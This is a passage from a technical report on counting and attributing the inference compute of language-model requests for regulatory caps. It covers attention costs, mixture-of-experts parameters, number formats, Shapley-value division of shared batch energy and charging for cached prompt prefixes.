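The indexer performs about 14 times as much arithmetic as the attention it selects entries for, and its work still grows with the length of the context. If a provider counted only the selected entries, the arithmetic per token in those layers would wrongly appear constant.

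DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2. V4-Pro uses more parameters per token, 49 billion against 37 billion, so its parameter term is about a third larger. Which model uses more operations per token therefore depends on the context length.

In future models, text length may not be enough to determine the number of operations. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tests a method in which the model declares which parts of its context to use. On V4-Flash, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, the declaration determines how many positions the indexer scans. Two requests with equally long prompts and answers could then take different numbers of operations, and the provider would have to log the scanned positions to count them.

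Linear attention avoids this growth. The model updates a fixed-size summary instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so the second term is constant per token. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers, the usual design for language models, with an architecture of this kind, whose total work grows only in proportion to the text's length.

### Mixture of experts and images

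For a mixture-of-experts model, P should be the number of active parameters, those that a token passes through. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but each token uses only 49 billion because each expert layer sends it to six of 384 experts, plus one that processes every token. The parameter term is therefore 9.8×10^10 FLOP per token. Using the total parameter count would give 3.2×10^12, about 33 times the correct figure.

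Images need an extra count if a separate network, the encoder, converts them into tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a serving system that runs vision encoding as its own stage before prefill and decode. Suppose an encoder with 1 billion parameters processes an image as 4,000 patches and merges them into 1,000 tokens for the example model. The encoder's parameter term is 8×10^12 FLOP, and the main model uses 1.4×10^14 FLOP to process the resulting tokens. Both figures exclude attention. The same count applies to audio that an encoder converts into tokens. In an encoder, every patch often attends to every other patch, which makes the attention term 4LdN² instead of 2LdN².

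### Differences between published counts

Researchers don't always count operations the same way. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profiling tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because the chip performs both in a single instruction. Chip makers count them as two when they state peak speeds, and so does Epoch AI. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) appears to count them as one, which halves the parameter term. Its attention formula gives a quarter of the usual figure.

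*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) errs in the other direction. It uses six operations per parameter for inference, but in *CWM*'s derivation that figure includes the backward pass, the part of training that calculates changes to the parameters. It also drops the attention term when the architecture is unknown. For the 8,000-token request above, this method would give 3.6×10^15 FLOP, nearly six times the roughly 6×10^14 given by the formulas in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. A regulator can remove this disagreement by writing the formula into the rule.

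Even an agreed formula may give a different count from the number of operations the chip executes. *Pagoda* (2025) compared calculated operations with readings from a hardware profiler for five neural networks. Four of the five calculations were within 15 percent of the profiler's figure, and three of those were within 10 percent. The fifth was for a network whose software used a shortcut that reduces the number of operations. These tests ran on small edge devices with batches large enough to fill the chip, so they offer some support for the method but don't establish how large its error is for language models on a shared server.

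### Number formats

A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Narrower numbers are less precise, but they take less memory and often let the chip work faster. The H100's peak speed, for example, is about twice as high for 8-bit as for 16-bit arithmetic. Converting a model to a narrower format doesn't change the number of operations, but if a regulator weighted operations by bit length, the 1.28×10^15 FLOP of the worked request would fall to 6.4×10^14 at 8 bits and 3.2×10^14 at 4 bits.

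In Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, Aguirre suggests standardising on 16-bit operations with "appropriate conversion factors", which he doesn't specify. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It requires developers to count either 16-bit equivalents or operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The rule is for training, but a rate cap could use the same rule. If the conversion followed bit length, as the treaty's measure of chip performance does, a 32-bit operation would count double and an 8-bit operation would still count as one.

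For a rate cap, that rule works better than a discount for narrow formats. With a discount, a provider could convert its model from 16 to 4 bits and generate four times as many tokens per second under the same cap. The lower precision might make the answers somewhat worse, but hardly in proportion to the added speed.

Mixed formats make conversion harder. DeepSeek-V4 stores most expert parameters and runs the indexer's attention in 4 bits, but its report gives savings in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", or equivalent 8-bit operations. According to the report, current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient. A conversion based on speed would therefore change with the hardware, even for the same model. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that a FLOP is becoming an inconsistent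 unit as chip designs and number formats diverge. A provider can at least keep separate totals for each format, so that a regulator can change the conversion later without losing the original count.

### Estimating a secret model from outside

The provider knows all the dimensions these formulas need, but outsiders usually don't, because the companies with the most capable closed models keep their parameter counts secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that estimates based on a model's price and speed can be off by a factor of two or more, since both also depend on hardware, batching and serving software.

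Li tried to infer a model's size from its knowledge instead. A model needs parameters to store obscure facts, so he asked models 1,400 factual questions and compared their scores with those of 93 open models of known size. When he left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90 percent prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction. Models that often refuse to answer can also look smaller than they are.

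Among mixture-of-experts models, the scores also follow total parameters more closely than active ones, but only active parameters enter the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three DeepSeek models with between 18 and 33 times as many total as active parameters. An outsider who correctly estimated V4-Pro's total at 1.6 trillion, allowed for a threefold error either way and applied that range of ratios would put the active count between 16 and 265 billion. The true figure is 49 billion, so the parameter term could be three times too low or more than five times too high. Not knowing the attention design adds a larger error at a context of one million tokens, where attending to every token with V4-Pro's heads would take about 80 times as much arithmetic as the compressed design.

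Aguirre's own figure for a secret model, the original GPT-4, seems to contain a much larger mistake. Keep the Future Human puts it at 560 TFLOP, or 5.6×10^14 FLOP, per token. At two operations per parameter, that would require 280 trillion active parameters, but the same chapter describes models with up to trillions. Aguirre probably confused tera with giga, since 560 billion operations would correspond to 280 billion active parameters. He uses the figure to estimate that matching the speed of human thought, which he puts at about seven tokens per second, takes 3×10^15 FLOP/s. With the smaller figure, it would take about 4×10^12 FLOP/s.

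## Dividing the cost that a whole batch shares

A regulator that counts operations can assign almost all of them to individual requests. If it measures energy, chip time or capacity instead, it also needs a rule for dividing the part that the whole batch shares, which is mainly used to read the weights once per step. Most research on such rules comes from people who want to bill customers or report carbon emissions, so it measures energy and time.

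### The Shapley value

Suppose two requests start together on one chip. Request A generates 100 tokens and request B generates 300. Reading the weights takes 2.6 joules per step and each token adds 0.03 joules, both close to the H100 measurements for Qwen2.5-7B. If we ignore the prompts, A would use 263 joules served alone and B would use 789. Together they use only 792, because they share the weight reads in the first 100 steps.

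If B joined first, A would add just 3 joules to the total. If A joined first, it would account for 263 joules and B would add 529. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages these added costs over every possible order of joining. A's share is (3 + 263)/2, or 133 joules, and B's is (789 + 529)/2, or 659. The general formula for N requests is

φ_i = (1/N!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

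Here v(S) is the energy needed to serve only the requests in the set S, P is the set of requests that joined before request i, and the sum covers all N! orders.

This is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable requests get equal shares, a request that never adds to the energy used gets a share of zero, and the shares of two separate amounts of energy can be added to give the shares of the combined amount. These conditions express an idea of fairness. A's 133 joules can't be measured on the chip, because in each of the first 100 steps the chip read the weights once and would have done the same if either request had been missing. A provider with another purpose could reasonably choose another rule. If it assigned each request only the energy that request adds to the other, A would get 3 joules and B 529, leaving 260 unassigned.

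Researchers compare other rules with the Shapley value using the normalised L1 error. This is the sum of the absolute differences between the two divisions, divided by the total being shared. Dividing the 792 joules in proportion to tokens gives A 198 joules and B 594. Each figure differs from the Shapley value by 65 joules, so the error is 130/792, or about 16 percent. Half of that, about 8 percent, is the fraction of the energy assigned to the wrong request. The error can reach 200 percent if the two divisions assign all the energy to different requests.

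Calculating the Shapley value directly requires the energy used by every subset of the requests in a batch. Two requests have three subsets to measure, eight have 255, and 32 have about 4.3 billion.

### Replaying every subset of eight requests

In the earlier of their two energy papers, Luo and colleagues measured all 255 subsets of each group of eight requests. Their test framework, JouleShare, replayed each subset on a real serving system and recorded the chip's power ten times a second. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four kinds of text, from short chats to long documents, with five groups for each combination of model and text. Each subset ran once with static batching, where all requests start together, and once with continuous batching, where they arrive half a second apart. This took 40,800 runs.

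The main rule they tested was division in proportion to tokens, counting prompt and answer tokens equally. It extends the method in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which calculates the energy of an average response from the energy per token on a fully loaded server. That average can be accurate even if applying the same energy per token to each request gives the wrong result for nearly all of them.

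On average, token division differed from the Shapley value by 0.440 with static batching and 0.458 with continuous batching, so it assigned 22 to 23 percent of the energy to the wrong requests. The error was smallest for chats, at 0.09 to 0.16 in static batches, because those requests were similar. In a set of artificial requests with deliberately varied lengths, the error reached 0.925.

One static batch contained two requests, one with a prompt of 8,254 tokens and an answer of 377, and the other with a prompt of 39 tokens and an answer of 376. Token division assigned them 2,527.6 and 121.5 joules, a ratio of 21 to 1. Their Shapley values were 974.6 and 533.2 joules, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. This was the worst case in the static tests, but token division typically assigns too much energy to long prompts and too little to long answers.

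Dividing the energy in proportion to what each request uses when served alone reduced the average error to 0.163 and 0.207, but a provider would have to run every request twice. Luo and colleagues also trained a regression, JCalib, to predict Shapley shares from token counts. Its errors were 0.116 and 0.177 without the additional runs. Neither rule accounts for how many other requests were present in each step, which token counts don't record.

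### StepSplit's formula

In their later paper, Luo and colleagues use the structure of a step to avoid measuring every subset. Their method, StepSplit, models the energy of step k as a shared cost plus the own cost of each request:

E_k = a + Σ_i e_ik

The shared cost a is mostly the energy used to read the weights. The own cost e_ik depends only on the work the step does for request i. It covers the arithmetic for each prompt token, attention within the prompt, the arithmetic for each answer token, and reading cached tokens.

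A provider finds these values by running artificial batches of known size for 2.5 to 17.8 minutes on each combination of model and hardware. On H100s, the shared energy was 0.172 to 0.212 joules per gigabyte of weights for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter example model, with 140 gigabytes of weights, would use about 24 to 30 joules of shared energy per step.

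With this structure, the Shapley value has a simple form:

φ_i = e_i + Σ_k a/m_k

Request i is assigned its own energy e_i, summed over all its steps, plus 1/m_k of the shared energy of each step k it takes part in, where m_k is the number of requests in that step. The derivation divides each step's shared energy separately. Any one request in a step would have made the weight read necessary, and adding the others doesn't repeat it. The requests are interchangeable with respect to the read, so they get equal shares, and the additivity condition lets us sum those shares over all steps. In the two-request example, A is assigned 3 joules of its own plus 100 × 2.6/2 joules of shared energy, which again gives 133 joules.

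The formula divides the shared cost by step because the chip reads the weights once per step, however long the step takes. Dividing it by time would count the 158-millisecond step with the long prompt as 23.6 weight reads instead of one. Luo and colleagues compared both rules with measured Shapley values in groups of eight under continuous batching. Dividing by time gave errors of 1.9 to 11.2 percent, and dividing by step gave errors of 1.1 to 2.7 percent.

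### A long prompt and a long answer

The table shows three of the eight requests in a static batch on Qwen2.5-7B. The token rule here counts an answer token as five prompt tokens, following Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. The last column counts two operations per parameter per token, excluding attention.

| Request | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Energy by tokens | Shapley value | Fair share of energy | Share of operations |
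|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 120 | 14 | 14.2 J | 7.6 J | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Long answer | 987 | 413 | 227.6 J | 356.8 J | 27% | 13% |
| Long prompt | 4,157 | 124 | 356.3 J | 126.8 J | 10% | 39% |

Token division assigned the long-prompt request 356.3 joules, 2.8 times its fair share of 126.8. Weight reads, which the whole batch shares, used 83.7 percent of the batch's energy, or about 2.7 joules in each of 413 steps. The long-prompt request took part in only 124 of those steps, always with at least four other requests. The formula therefore assigns it about 52 joules for weight reads and about 75 for energy used only for that request. The long-answer request took part in every step and was alone in the last 14, so the formula assigns it 357 joules, about 324 of them for weight reads.

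The last two columns matter more for a cap on operations. The long-prompt request accounts for 39 percent of the arithmetic but only 10 percent of the energy, because prefill processes thousands of tokens for one weight read, while decode needs a new read for each token of the answer. A regulator that used fair energy shares to estimate operations would put the long prompt at a quarter of its true count and the long answer at twice its true count. Dividing by tokens works poorly for energy but well for operations, as long as each processed token counts once and the contexts are short enough that attention compute is negligible.

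Even a fair energy share depends on how busy the server is. Luo and colleagues served the same 32 requests first in a batch of 32 and then as part of a batch of 256. In the larger batch, the requests' fair shares fell to between 29 and 86 percent of their earlier values, and fell most for long answers. Under an energy cap, the energy attributed to an agent would therefore fall at peak hours even if it processed the same tokens.

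The result also depends on whether the division is by request or by user. Suppose an agent has 99 requests in a step and one other user has one. Dividing by request assigns the agent 99 percent of the weight read, while dividing by user assigns each of them half. Luo and colleagues divide by request and add up the results for each user. Dividing by request suits a cap better, because the agent's total stays the same if its operator spreads the 99 requests over several accounts. The total also rises when the agent runs more requests in parallel.

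### Replaying the schedule under continuous batching

With static batching, removing a request leaves the steps of the others unchanged, but with continuous batching, a request can delay others and so change which of them run together. Suppose A's long prompt delays B's answer, and C arrives in the meantime. B and C then share some steps in the server's log, although without A, B would have finished before C arrived. In an example from Luo and colleagues, nine logged steps include B or C, and three of those include both. Without A, B and C would need twelve steps and share none. The energy of serving B and C alone therefore includes twelve weight reads, whereas counting their steps in the log would give nine.

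StepSplit finds the missing steps by replaying the scheduler, the part of the serving software that decides which requests enter each step. The scheduler makes the same decisions given the same arrival times, prompt lengths and answer lengths, so an ordinary processor can work out the steps for any subset of requests without using the AI chips. A second formula predicts how long each step would have lasted, which determines which requests would have arrived by the next one.

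For eight requests, StepSplit replays all 255 subsets. For larger groups, it draws random orders in which requests join and estimates only the difference between the replayed result and the simple formula. This takes 4 to 870 times fewer samples than estimating the whole Shapley value. On 32 processor cores, the largest groups took under three minutes. A provider can keep running totals with the simple formula, as Luo and colleagues do in an online ledger, and correct them afterwards.

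The correction matters in busy periods. For 128 requests taken from a record of real conversations and sped up tenfold, the simple formula was off by 17.9 percent. With the replay, the error was at most 3.8 percent in groups of up to 128 such requests. When requests go to several machines, the replay also has to include the router. In a test with two groups of chips, errors were between 7.0 and 17.8 percent when every request stayed in the group the router had originally chosen, and between 2.0 and 6.4 percent when requests could move between groups in the replay.

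Most of the correction reduces the charge for long prompts. While a long prefill delays the batch, new requests accumulate, and they later share weight reads that they would otherwise have needed separately. The Shapley value credits the long prompt with the energy this saves. That makes sense for an electricity bill but less sense for a cap, where an agent's figure would fall because the agent had slowed down other customers.

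### Splitting the cost of each expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, the shared energy of a step usually grows with the number of requests, because more requests use more experts, whose weights must be read. When the number of requests rose from one to eight, the shared energy of a step rose from 2.5 to 5.9 joules for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. It rose by only 4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, which uses all its weights for every token.

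StepSplit then divides the read of each expert's weights equally among the requests whose tokens used that expert, and the read of the remaining weights equally among all requests in the step. If requests A, B and C share a step and only A uses expert 7, A is assigned that whole read. If all three use expert 12, each is assigned a third of the read. The provider needs a log of which experts every request used. The rule also assumes that a request would have used the same experts in any other batch, which may not be true in models that limit how many tokens each expert can process.

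In 12 groups of 16 to 64 requests, this rule had errors of 0.7 to 3.6 percent, compared with 1.1 to 6.5 percent for dividing the whole shared cost equally. Luo and colleagues gave both rules the actual steps of each subset and fitted the costs on the same groups, so the test conditions were easier than those a provider would face.

### How well StepSplit matches measured values

Luo and colleagues tested StepSplit with 529,513 runs on three generations of Nvidia chips. They used seven openly available models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and took request lengths from records of real traffic. For groups of eight requests, they measured the energy of every subset. For larger groups, they added requests one at a time in random orders and measured the energy after each addition. The table gives the range of normalised L1 errors.

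| Batching | Requests | StepSplit | JCalib regression | Token division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 8–256 | 0.4–4.3% | 8.6–26.6% | 13.4–61.3% |
| Continuous | 8–128 | 0.5–6.4% | 8.0–56.0% | 20.6–71.7% |

Some of StepSplit's remaining error comes from uncertainty in the sampled Shapley values it was compared with. In static batches of 64 to 256 requests, the measured error was 1.5 to 4.3 percent, while the uncertainty in the Shapley values was 1.4 to 4.1 percent. The test therefore can't determine how much of the measured error is due to StepSplit itself.

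Even when the error for a batch is small, the error for a single request could be large. In the static groups of eight, estimates for half of all requests were within 1.1 percent of the measured share. For requests that used more than 1 percent of their batch's energy, 95 percent of estimates were within 5.6 percent of the measured share in the static groups, and within 8.9 percent with continuous batching.

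Token division did worst on traffic from AI agents, where a cap would matter most. In groups of eight requests from a record of agent traffic, its average error was 98.7 percent, meaning it assigned about half the energy to the wrong requests. On coding requests with long prompts and short answers, the error was 18.5 percent. Only 18 percent of the energy in those batches was shared, so token counts tracked most of the energy use.

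The results support StepSplit for the systems Luo and colleagues tested, but none of the seven models was a closed commercial one, and the largest batch had 256 requests. Most tests ran with prefix caching off, though a smaller set with it on gave similar accuracy. StepSplit also divides only the energy used by the AI chips, which draw about 75 percent of a server's power. The same formula could divide another quantity with a fixed part per step, but these tests don't show how accurately.

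### Dividing chip time

*LLMVisor* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to estimate how long a step takes, so that customers can reserve a fraction of a chip's time while still sharing batches with others. Like Ramani and Tantawi's formula, it starts with a fixed time per step. It then adds terms for the tokens each request processes, the cached context it reads, the square of its prompt length and the number of requests. The coefficients come from short test runs, with separate sets for prefill and decode and for lightly and heavily loaded chips. The formula takes microseconds to evaluate, so the scheduler can use it before every step.

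Jin and colleagues tested the formula on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For decode steps, the 90th-percentile error in predicted duration averaged about 6 percent across the configurations, compared with 21 percent for a formula based on token counts. For prefill, the errors were 2 and 5 percent, respectively, after the researchers excluded two outlying results.

These figures measure how well the formula predicts the length of a whole step. The formula can predict that length well and still divide the time unfairly among requests. It assigns most terms to particular requests, but Jin and colleagues give no rule for dividing the fixed time, which makes up nearly all of a lightly filled decode step. Their tests also treat prefill and decode as separate steps, whereas many servers mix the two in the same step.

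A customer's bill can differ more than threefold depending on whether the shared cost is divided by tokens or by time. In *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, Urista (2026) served four artificial customers with Qwen2.5-7B on one H100. One of them, a search service, sent prompts of 600 to 1,400 tokens and received answers of 16 to 64 tokens. Dividing the bill by tokens gave the search service a share of 16.5 to 18.9 percent, depending on the load. Dividing it by time, with each 50-millisecond interval split equally among the requests in progress, gave it 4.7 to 5.3 percent.

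He ran each load only once, for two minutes, so the exact difference is uncertain. But when he discarded the first ten seconds of each run and recalculated both shares for every ten-second window, tokens gave the search service the larger share each time.

Urista doesn't regard either figure as true. Equal division of time assigns as much to a request that is waiting for its prefill as to one that is generating an answer. A Shapley division of energy would probably fall between the two figures, because it assigns long prompts the energy used for their arithmetic but divides the energy of weight reads by step. With four customers, measuring it would require testing only 15 combinations of customers at each load.

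In a simulation of similar traffic, Urista also divided the bill by how much memory each request's key-value cache occupied and for how long. The search service's share was 16.7 percent by tokens, 10.5 percent by time and about 4.7 percent by memory. Its requests have long prompts but finish quickly, so they occupy memory only briefly. In another experiment, with a small model on an ordinary processor, he also calculated operations. Tokens and operations both gave the search service about 45 percent, while measured time gave it 12.4 percent. Dividing by tokens therefore matched the operation count, even though it looks very inaccurate when the aim is to divide energy or time.

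### Who should bear idle capacity

Even an exact division of every step leaves out chips that are waiting for work, and how much of a server is idle depends on what we measure. On Urista's H100, the standard utilisation reading rose only from 97 percent at the lowest load to 99 percent at the highest, while the server went on to complete seven times as many requests per second. At least one request was nearly always running, so the server had almost no idle time, but more than 90 percent of its capacity was idle when measured by memory, since requests never filled more than 8.1 percent of the key-value cache.

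Some chips sit idle for much longer. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of about 1,000 AI services at the Chinese company Ant Group, all chosen for their low traffic. Together they held around 4,000 chips. About 3,000 of these chips belonged to services that received no user requests, which the company kept ready for later tests or in case it had to return to an older version. On another 1,100 chips, at most 38 percent of the time could have gone to other work if the services could wake within seconds. Shi and colleagues propose billing each service for the time it holds chips, so that a sleeping service pays nothing for them.

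Google includes standby machines in the energy of each prompt. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that users depend on this reserve to handle traffic spikes and machine failures. They estimate that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 watt-hours if only the active AI chips are counted. The higher figure also includes ordinary processors, memory and cooling, so idle machines account for only part of the difference.

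Another approach assigns idle power to whoever reserved the machines. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), which describes how Google allocates emissions among its internal users, separates the power that machines draw when idle from the power added by their work. In one cluster, over a week in September 2023, idle power was slightly larger than the added power. The method uses both the resources each user reserves and their hourly usage.

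Under a cap on executed operations, idle chips add nothing to anyone's total. Under a cap on capacity, the terms of service are a reasonable basis for deciding whose total includes idle chips. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) surveys what providers sell, from dedicated chips and guaranteed throughput to cheap batch processing that runs when the provider has spare capacity. A customer with dedicated chips can use their full speed at any moment, so a regulator worried about how fast a system could run has good reason to count all of that capacity, including the idle part. A guaranteed rate would count in full for the same reason. Customers of the cheap batch service have no claim on idle chips, so their total should include only the capacity they use.

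On a shared service without reservations, dividing idle capacity among whoever is online would give misleading rates. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 10^18 FLOP/s. Each user would be assigned 10^14 FLOP/s when 10,000 people are online at noon, but 10^17 when ten are online at night, a thousand times as much for the same conversation.

Urista recommends recording idle capacity as a separate item and distributing it only under an explicit policy. In his simulation, where memory determined the bill, keeping idle capacity separate left 84.5 percent of the cost unassigned, while spreading it over the customers left 9.1 percent unassigned. A business eventually has to recover the cost of idle capacity from someone, but a regulator can leave it with the provider, because the customers' figures don't have to add up to the cluster's capacity.

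## Charging for prompt text that is computed once and reused

Requests in the same step share a weight read. Prefix caching also lets requests that never run together share the prefill of their common opening text. This prefill is arithmetic, so even a regulator that counts only executed operations needs a rule for dividing it.

### How a server finds a stored prefix

A server can reuse a token's keys and values only if all the text before that token is identical, because attention mixes earlier tokens into the numbers that represent later ones. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) describes how two common serving programs check for a match. vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a hash, a short code computed from its tokens and the tokens before it. If a new prompt produces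 the same hash, vLLM reuses the block. SGLang keeps stored texts in a tree and compares each new prompt with them token by token. If two prompts share only their first 1,000 tokens, vLLM reuses 62 whole blocks, or 992 tokens, while SGLang reuses all 1,000.

A small difference at the start of a prompt can prevent reuse of everything after it. In an example from *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a server that receives the same 64,000-token document after 100 different openings may store up to 100 copies of the document's cache. An auditor therefore can't tell from a prompt's length how much of it the server computed. The provider has to log the number of cached tokens for each request.

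Later requests avoid the prefill, but each of their own tokens still has to attend to the cached text. For N new tokens after c cached ones, the formula for operations becomes

FLOP = 2PN + 2Ld[(c + N)² − c²]

The first term depends only on the new tokens, but the second also grows with the length of the cached prefix. Suppose a session on the 70-billion-parameter example model has a cached prefix of 20,000 tokens and processes 1,000 new tokens, including both question and answer. Multiplying by the parameters takes 1.4×10^14 FLOP, and attention takes another 5.4×10^13, nearly all of it for the cached text. These operations are attributed to the session regardless of how the computation of the prefix is divided. Luo and colleagues treat energy the same way in StepSplit.

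### Three rules for a 20,000-token prompt

Suppose the 20,000 tokens are a company's system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, and 1,000 sessions use them. Prefill for the prompt takes about 2.8×10^15 FLOP, excluding attention within the prompt, which would add 19 percent. The provider could charge all of this to the session that triggered the computation, split it equally among the sessions, or charge every session in full.

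| Rule | First session | Each of the other 999 | Sum over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the first session | 2.8×10^15 | 0 | 2.8×10^15 |
| Split equally | 2.8×10^12 | 2.8×10^12 | 2.8×10^15 |
| Charge each in full | 2.8×10^15 | 2.8×10^15 | 2.8×10^18 |

Charging the first session for computing the prompt keeps the total correct and matches what the chips did at each moment. The provider can apply the rule immediately because it doesn't depend on who uses the prompt later. But the first session would be charged about 15 times as much as a later session with an equally long question and answer, only because it arrived first.

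An equal split also keeps the total correct, and it suits billing better because sessions that benefit equally pay equally. Each session's share is its Shapley value, because if the 1,000 sessions joined in a random order, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that made the prefill necessary. This share adds only about 1.4 percent to the compute a session uses for its own 1,000 tokens, much less than the compute needed to attend to the prompt.

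When prompts overlap only partly, the compute for each shared block is split equally among the sessions that include it. If ten of the sessions also include the same 5,000-token manual after the system prompt, each of those ten is charged a tenth of the manual's 7×10^14 FLOP, or 7×10^13 FLOP, plus 2.8×10^12 FLOP for the system prompt.

Under Aguirre's causal definition, every session is charged for the full prompt, because each answer depends on all of it. The charges for 1,000 sessions add up to 1,000 times the prompt computation the chips executed, so this rule can't be used to divide a bill or check a cluster's total. It still works for comparing one system with a cap, if each computation counts only once per system. An agent that ran all 1,000 sessions would have 2.8×10^15 FLOP for the prompt in its causal graph, not 2.8×10^18. In Aguirre's rate, a prompt already counted for the previous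 output cancels out, just as training does.

The full charge is harder to evade than the other two. If the provider charges only the first session, an operator can submit a long document from a separate account and let its agent reuse the cache without a charge. If the provider splits the charge equally, the operator can reduce the agent's share by sending the same document from many accounts. Neither method works if the regulator can identify all the operator's accounts and add up their charges, because the total then includes all the compute used to process the document.

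Actual prices don't follow any of the three rules. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a token from the cache costs roughly a tenth as much as processing it afresh. At that discount, the 1,000 sessions would together pay for about 101 prefills of the prompt, though the server ran only one. The price may also cover memory and attention to the cached text, but a regulator couldn't use it to estimate operations. In Urista's simulation, discounting cached tokens by this much and counting each answer token four times reduced an agent-running customer's share of the bill from 72.4 to 59.4 percent. That customer used 71.2 percent of the measured compute time, so plain token counts were closer.

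### Testing the equal split

Luo and colleagues compared the first two rules with measured Shapley values for energy. They used four groups of eight requests on Qwen2.5-7B and emptied the cache before every run. Two groups came from a record of agent traffic. In the third, eight conversations shared a 1,024-token system prompt, and in the fourth, each prompt extended the previous one, as in a multi-turn conversation. They tested each group with static and continuous batching.

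StepSplit with an equal split of cached blocks had normalised L1 errors of 0.002 to 0.011, close to the measurement noise of 0.003 to 0.008. Charging each block to the request that computed it gave errors of 0.020 to 0.132, so at worst it assigned 6.6 percent of the energy to the wrong requests. Token billing that counted cached tokens as if the server had computed them had errors of 0.538 to 1.417. Caching caused only part of these errors, since token division was off by 98.7 percent on average for agent traffic without caching.

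The choice between the first two rules can matter much more for operations than for energy. The cache saved only 5 to 25 percent of the energy in these groups, because much of the energy went into reading weights during decode. If eight of the example sessions shared the 20,000-token prompt, its prefill would account for 64 percent of their operations. Charging all of it to the first session would change the sessions' figures by an average of about 113 percent compared with an equal split. With 1,000 sessions, the average difference would fall to 3 percent, but the first session's figure would still be 15 times what it would be under an equal split.

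### How much text agents reuse

Coding agents reuse nearly all their prompt text. Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The providers reported that 95.7 percent of prompt tokens in these sessions came from the cache. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) calculated how much reuse would be possible in other workloads if a server never discarded anything from its cache.

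| Workload | Share reused | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, after a tool returns a result | 97.5% | Reported by providers |
| Coding agents, after a message from the user | 84.4% | Reported by providers |
| Open-ended chat (WildChat) | 74% | Possible without eviction |
| Questions about retrieved documents (RAGBench) | 71% | Possible without eviction |
| Research agent with parallel branches | 20% | Possible without eviction |

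The research agent averaged 39.5 model calls per task but reused little prompt text because it spread the calls over many short, separate contexts. A regulator therefore can't apply one typical cache hit rate to all agents.

The rates for chat and retrieved documents are similar, but Chen and colleagues found that chats mostly reused their own history, while document questions mostly reused text from other sessions. The cost of text reused within one session doesn't have to be divided between sessions. Charging the first request, splitting the cost among the session's requests, and counting each computation once all give the same session total.

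In long sessions, charging each request as if none of its prompt were cached would greatly overstate the compute it used. Zhu and colleagues report medians of 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens per model call. On the example model, a call of that size takes about 4.9×10^14 FLOP, more than two thirds of it for attention to the cached text. Processing the whole prompt again would take about 3.6×10^16 FLOP, or about 70 times as much.

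*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform over a year, with cache counts for the last two months. Most requests reused either almost none or almost all of their prompt text, and a model popular for coding and agents had higher hit rates than two models used more for chat and reasoning. The paper cites earlier work that found cache hits between users to be rare, but Anwar and Keshvadi cite a search service in which more than 94 percent of request tokens recur across users. How a provider divides charges for reused text between customers may therefore hardly matter on one service but affect most of the prefill on another.

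### When later users are unknown

To split the computation equally, the provider needs to know the final number of users, which it doesn't know when the first session ends. *How to Price Shared Optimizations in the Cloud* (2012) describes a method for users who are known in advance. The provider divides the cost equally, removes anyone who bid less than that share, and repeats this with the remaining users until everyone left is willing to pay their share. Sessions on a public service don't submit bids beforehand. If the provider expected 1,000 sessions and only 200 arrived, each would have been charged a fifth of its correct share, leaving 2.2×10^15 FLOP unassigned.

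The provider could instead charge the first session for all of the prompt's compute and issue refunds as other sessions reuse it. The nth session is charged 1/n of the compute, and that amount is credited equally to the earlier sessions. The first session's charge falls from 2.8×10^15 to 1.4×10^15 FLOP when a second session arrives and to 9.3×10^14 when a third does. This works for a monthly invoice, but a regulator enforcing a limit on speed can't wait to see whether later sessions will reduce the charge.

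Sessions that arrive late would often change the shares substantially, because many shared blocks are used by only a few sessions. In seven of the 13 workloads where Chen and colleagues could identify individual blocks, blocks used by at most five sessions took up between 71 and 91 percent of the memory for text shared across sessions.

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by settling charges at the end of each time window. They divide the compute for prefixes computed in a window among the requests that arrive in it, and charge nothing for prefixes that were already cached when it began. If 100 of the 1,000 sessions arrived in the first window, each would be charged 2.8×10^13 FLOP and the remaining 900 nothing. The total would be correct, but the shares would depend on where the provider set the window boundary. As the windows get shorter, the rule approaches charging the first session.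 Charging the first session is probably more practical for a cap because it depends only on work the server has already done.

### Eviction and repeated computation

A cached prefix takes up memory that the server may need for something else. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, needs 128 KiB per token, so a 20,000-token prompt would occupy about 2.4 GiB. When the server runs short of memory, it evicts cached text and has to repeat the prefill if a later request includes that text.

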